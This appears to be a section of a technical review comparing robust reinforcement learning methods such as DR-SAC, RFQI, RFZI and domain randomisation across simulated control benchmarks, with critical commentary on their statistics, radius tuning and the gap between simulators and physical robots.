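Researchers usually train a policy in one simulator and then run it in altered copies. They change a physical parameter, such as a robot's mass or the damping in its joints, or add noise to its sensors or motors. They then plot the average return against the size of the change. A robust policy's return should fall less than an ordinary policy's as the change grows. According to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), most of these tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple robots learn to walk, hop or reach.

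If a robust policy outperforms a baseline in an experiment, the worst-case update is one possible reason. The researchers may also have chosen the radius to suit the test, or picked a baseline that performs badly even when the environment doesn't change.

### DR-SAC on five control tasks

*DR-SAC* trains every method on the same data, a million transitions recorded in each unaltered simulator by a policy that acted randomly 30% or 50% of the time. It reports the average return over 50 episodes for each altered setting. It also adds HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, to the tasks described earlier. The last column of the table gives the KL radius that did best for each task.

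| Task | Change during testing | DR-SAC's result | Best δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length changed by 20% | 35% better than SAC | 0.5 |
| Cartpole | Sensor noise, standard deviation 0.2 or 0.3 | Over 75% better than SAC and DDPG, another non-robust method | 0.75 |
| LunarLander | Engine power changed by 20% | 240, with every other method below 180 | 0.25 |
| LunarLander | Engine power cut by 30% | 9.8 times SAC's score | 0.25 |
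| Reacher | Sensor noise | Best at every noise level | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Back-leg damping changed by up to 50% | Above 6,300, while SAC falls below 5,950 | 0.2 |

The LunarLander result at 20% is the most convincing, because a score of 200 counts as solving the task and only DR-SAC stayed above it. The factor of 9.8 is less informative, because LunarLander scores can be negative and a ratio becomes very large when the lower score is close to zero. Scores of 196 and 20 give the same factor of 9.8 as scores of 49 and 5.

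On HalfCheetah, DR-SAC's advantage was about 6%, rising to 10% when the researchers changed the stiffness of the front leg by 80%. On Reacher, the paper reports that DR-SAC clearly outperformed SAC when the joints became harder to move, but the bands showing the spread of returns overlapped so much that the researchers left them out of the plot. Averaging over 50 episodes removes most of the luck in the test runs but not the luck in training, which can produce quite different policies from the same algorithm.

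The researchers tried between three and ten radii per task and kept the one with the best overall robustness. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of perturbations for choosing the radius. If they chose it on the same runs that they report, part of the reported advantage comes from selection. Among ten equally good policies, the highest-scoring one lands on average about 1.5 standard errors above its true mean by luck alone. On LunarLander, the best radius was the smallest one they tried, so a smaller one might have done better.

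The comparison with RFQI, the total variation method, also favours DR-SAC because RFQI ran at whatever radius was best for DR-SAC, although KL and total variation balls of the same radius are very different. RFQI and its non-robust version, FQI, performed badly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even before anything changed. The researchers suggest that this is because both algorithms choose only actions similar to the recorded ones, many of which were random. Their results on those two tasks therefore can't show whether DR-SAC is more robust, so the useful comparison there is with SAC.

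Some of the largest gains occur under sensor noise, which does not change the transitions and which the KL ball does not model. A policy that avoids delicate situations may also cope better with noisy readings, but that would be a side effect of the method.

### Tests of RFQI and RFZI

RFQI did better in the paper that introduced it, *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which tested it on Cartpole, Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Cartpole, when each action had a 40% chance of being replaced by a disturbance, RFQI's average return was 75% higher than FQI's. On Hopper, when the stiffness of the foot joint was raised from 0 to 15, FQI's return was about 1,400 and RFQI's was 3,200. TD3, a strong non-robust algorithm that learns by acting in the simulator, did well near the original settings but lost more as the changes grew.

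When the Hopper tests were repeated on a standard public dataset, with changes to gravity, damping and friction, RFQI again lost less than FQI, so the gain is less likely to have come from an unusual dataset. The radius was tuned over five values between 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 worked best on both Cartpole and Hopper.

On Cartpole, RFQI only matched a "soft-robust" method that trains on several models from the uncertainty set and optimises average performance across them. That method needs simulators for all the models, while RFQI used data from only one. The soft-robust method performed poorly on the MuJoCo tasks, so Panaganti and colleagues dropped it from most of the Hopper comparisons.

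Zhang and colleagues tested RFZI, the method for KL penalties, on a ring of 100 states. The agent moves left, moves right or stays, and sometimes misses its target by one step. Some zones give higher rewards but carry a higher risk of landing on a bad state. They measured each policy by its lowest return over KL balls of increasing radius. RFZI's policies had higher worst-case returns than the nominal model's optimal policy, and the gap was wider at smaller λ, where the adversary is stronger.

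A smaller ring of 14 states, with policies computed exactly rather than by sampling, shows how the penalty changes behaviour. With a 2% chance of missing and λ = 10, the agent stays on the highest-reward state, in the risky zone. With λ = 1, it moves to the medium-risk zone, or to the safest zone if the chance of missing rises to 30%. The more cautious policies had lower worst-case returns when the ball was small and higher ones when it was large.

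In these tests the gain must come from the operator, because the baseline is the best possible nominal policy. The changes tested are also the ones a KL penalty is meant to guard against. But a measure based on KL worst cases favours methods that optimise against KL worst cases, as in Iyengar's test. RFZI's training also became unstable as λ got smaller, and its results depended on careful tuning of the learning rate and batch size. A typical run took about five hours on a modern graphics card, even though the problem was small enough to solve with a table.

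### What a ball does when the simulator has no randomness

The ring has random transitions, and LunarLander adds a little randomness to its engines. In Pendulum, Cartpole and the MuJoCo tasks, however, the state and motor command fully determine the next state. This difference affects how to interpret the results above.

With a longer pendulum, the same push leads to a different next state. As explained earlier, no KL ball contains such a change, and neither does any total variation ball of radius below 1. The lower bound on a policy's return therefore doesn't apply to these tests. The tests are evidence of how the policies behave, but a good result doesn't confirm the theory.

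A KL ball around a deterministic transition contains no other distribution, so with exact transitions DR-SAC would be ordinary SAC at every radius. It differs in practice because its ball is centered on the output of a learned generative model, a VAE, which produces a spread of next states around the true one. By the small-ball approximation, the update subtracts about √(2δ) times the standard deviation of the value over that spread, or one standard deviation at δ = 0.5.

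This penalty discourages actions whose value would drop sharply if the robot ended up slightly off course, which could plausibly help when the physics changes. But the size of the penalty depends on how blurred the VAE is as well as on δ. On Pendulum, the researchers tried VAEs with 1 to 50 internal dimensions, and the method kept its advantage over SAC with 5 to 20. They describe the method as largely insensitive to this choice. Their ablations don't include SAC trained on the VAE's samples with a radius of zero, which would separate the effect of the ball from the effect of the generated data.

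For RFQI, the total variation ball around a certain next state s' gives the contamination formula from earlier. With a fail state worth 0, the exact target is

r + γ(1 − δ)V(s')

This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.5, the settings for Cartpole and Hopper, the discount factor falls to 0.495 and the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 2. An imperfect network for the dual variable lowers the target further. RFQI could still perform well because it chooses only among actions similar to the recorded ones, many of which came from a well-trained policy. Panaganti and colleagues ran FQI with a discount factor of 0.99, but they would also have needed to run it with one near 0.5 to find out whether RFQI's robustness comes from anything more than a short horizon.

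### Randomised simulators and trained adversaries

The main alternative to robust operators changes the simulator instead of the Bellman update. Domain randomisation draws masses, friction and other parameters at random from chosen ranges before each training episode, and an ordinary algorithm learns one policy for the whole range of simulators. Adversarial training adds a second agent that learns to make the first one fail, for example by pushing the robot.

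Domain randomisation maximises the average return over the ranges, which can lead to a different decision from the robust operator's. If the breakable machine's breakdown probability is drawn evenly between 0 and 0.0082, the values that the KL ball of radius 0.01 allows, the machine is worth about 73 on average. The policy from domain randomisation therefore keeps it. The robust operator gives the machine a value of 55, so the robust policy trades it for the income worth 60.

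*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these methods on five MuJoCo tasks, varying three physical parameters per task over wide ranges. In the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, the torso mass ranged from 0.1 to 3.0, with a normal value of 0.33. The researchers trained each method for five million steps with each of ten random seeds, then tested it on a grid of settings across the same ranges.

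The table gives scores averaged over the five tasks, scaled so that TD3, which trained only with the normal physical parameters, scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. M2TD3 learns a value function that takes the physical parameters as an input and trains an adversary to pick the worst ones. In RARL, the adversary applies forces to the robot, and in NR-MDP it interferes with the actions.

| Method | Worst setting | Average over settings |
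|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation did best on average and M2TD3 did best in the worst setting, as their objectives would predict. The second result is less certain, because the gap of 0.48 is only about one standard error, given ten seeds and a reported spread of about ±1 for both methods. M2TD3 was clearly ahead on Ant, at 1 against 0.06, but domain randomisation was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. According to the paper's text, RARL beat domain randomisation in the worst setting on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but its table has domain randomisation ahead on all three.

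RARL had a better worst-case return than ordinary training but a lower average return. NR-MDP did worse than ordinary training on both measures. Eysenbach and Levine had compared maximum-entropy training with two robust methods, one of which was NR-MDP, so matching NR-MDP may not be a demanding standard.

Zouitine and colleagues left out every method based on a divergence ball. They argue that methods trained only on the nominal simulator perform worse because they can't use samples from the others, and that such methods generally don't scale to complex benchmarks. Their experiments don't test either claim, but the first claim is reasonable. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 were trained on the whole range of settings used in testing, whereas a ball method would have had to generalise from one. For the same reason, the results are limited as evidence about changes outside the chosen ranges.

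The *DR-SAC* paper does not compare its method with domain randomisation or adversarial training. Its setting partly explains this, because a learner with only recorded data has no simulator to randomise. The experiments therefore don't show which approach is better for a developer who has an adjustable simulator.

### Larger benchmarks

Results from separate papers are hard to combine because each team picks its own tasks, perturbations and baselines. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) names RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as the libraries dedicated to robustness and describes standard frameworks as still emerging.

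Robust-Gymnasium, the collection of more than 60 tasks by Gu and colleagues, allows disturbances during testing only or during both training and testing. Testing-only disturbances match the problem robust operators are meant to solve, because the learner never sees the change in advance. Gu and colleagues tried both designs on HalfCheetah, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions. The performance of PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms, fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most when the noise appeared only in testing.

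The robust methods they tested were OMPO, RSC, ATLA and DBC, none of which uses a divergence ball. For these, the disturbances were also present in training. The paper reports the results as learning curves:

- OMPO, which aims to handle changes in both the policy and the dynamics, did much worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied, and on Hopper when the robot's body changed shape.
- RSC, which rewrites its training data to break misleading correlations, was more stable than ATLA and DBC on two robot-arm tasks. In one of them, the distance to a door and the height of its handle changed together. It was slow to train because it generates extra data as it learns.

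Gu and colleagues also let a language model choose the disturbances to Ant's observations. These disturbances hurt PPO more than random noise from the same range did. A policy that withstands random changes can therefore still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen ones. Most of the tests above used only fixed or random changes.

*RobustRLlib* (October 2026) is the largest comparison so far, and it includes a ball method, RFQI. It covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms, among them domain randomisation and RARL, under 220 altered settings. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained each algorithm with five random seeds and ran 20 episodes per setting. Scores are scaled so that 0 and 100 match fixed reference returns for each task.

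The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew, and the robust methods' advantage shrank where it would have been most useful. One would expect this if the robust methods protect only against environments close to the training one, though it could also mean that the most severe changes make some tasks nearly impossible for any policy.

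When only the dynamics changed, domain randomisation combined with SAC did best among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator. The paper calls this combination DR-SAC, but it is unrelated to the KL method of that name. Among offline methods, which learn from fixed datasets, the best were those that train on a learned model of the dynamics, such as FWM, which generates several future steps at once. RFQI was not among the best, although it is designed for changed dynamics. Most offline methods scored close to the standard algorithms they build on. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets cover too few of the tested changes, and that the caution offline methods already need may leave little room for improvement.

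The type of change a method is meant to handle did not reliably predict where it did best. RORL, which smooths its policy against sensor errors, was the strongest robust offline method overall. When the researchers combined several kinds of change, RORL and the strongest online method both fell below half of their normal scores. On Hopper, delays between command and movement reduced the score by about two thirds. On an object-pushing task, moving the goal reduced the score by about a quarter, and a robust operator with a fixed reward does not guard against that change.

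A policy with a high return can also be unsafe. In a simulated drawer-opening task, PPO with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% performance of SPiDR-PPO, a method that penalises actions when its randomised models' safety predictions differ. But SPiDR-PPO kept the joints within their limits in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation did so in none. RAMU-PPO, the other method with a safety constraint, applies risk measures to uncertain transition models, which is equivalent to a robust Bellman update by the duality theorem for risk measures. The researchers conclude that only SPiDR-PPO and RAMU-PPO kept both performance and safety high on this task and on a simulated walking humanoid.

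### Physical machines

All of these experiments, including those with humanoids and robot arms, ran in simulators, and the papers that introduced RFQI, RFZI and DR-SAC report no tests on a physical machine. Changing the mass or friction in a simulator tests a policy against errors that the experimenter anticipated. A real robot also differs from the simulator in ways that no adjustable parameter describes, and protection against those differences is a major reason to use robust operators.

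Chen, Hu and colleagues studied a policy that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and inserts a battery into a computer mouse. They measured how large each kind of disturbance normally is on the real robot, then tested the policy in simulation. At the largest tested levels, the policy kept 95% of its performance under changed gravity but only 33% when the images were blurred. Protecting such a robot against changed dynamics would leave it vulnerable to blurred images, which are the more serious problem.

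Domain randomisation has a stronger practical record. Zouitine and colleagues cite convincing applications of it, including OpenAI's 2019 work on a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. But nobody in these studies compared randomisation with a robust operator on a real machine, so the record doesn't prove that randomisation works better there.
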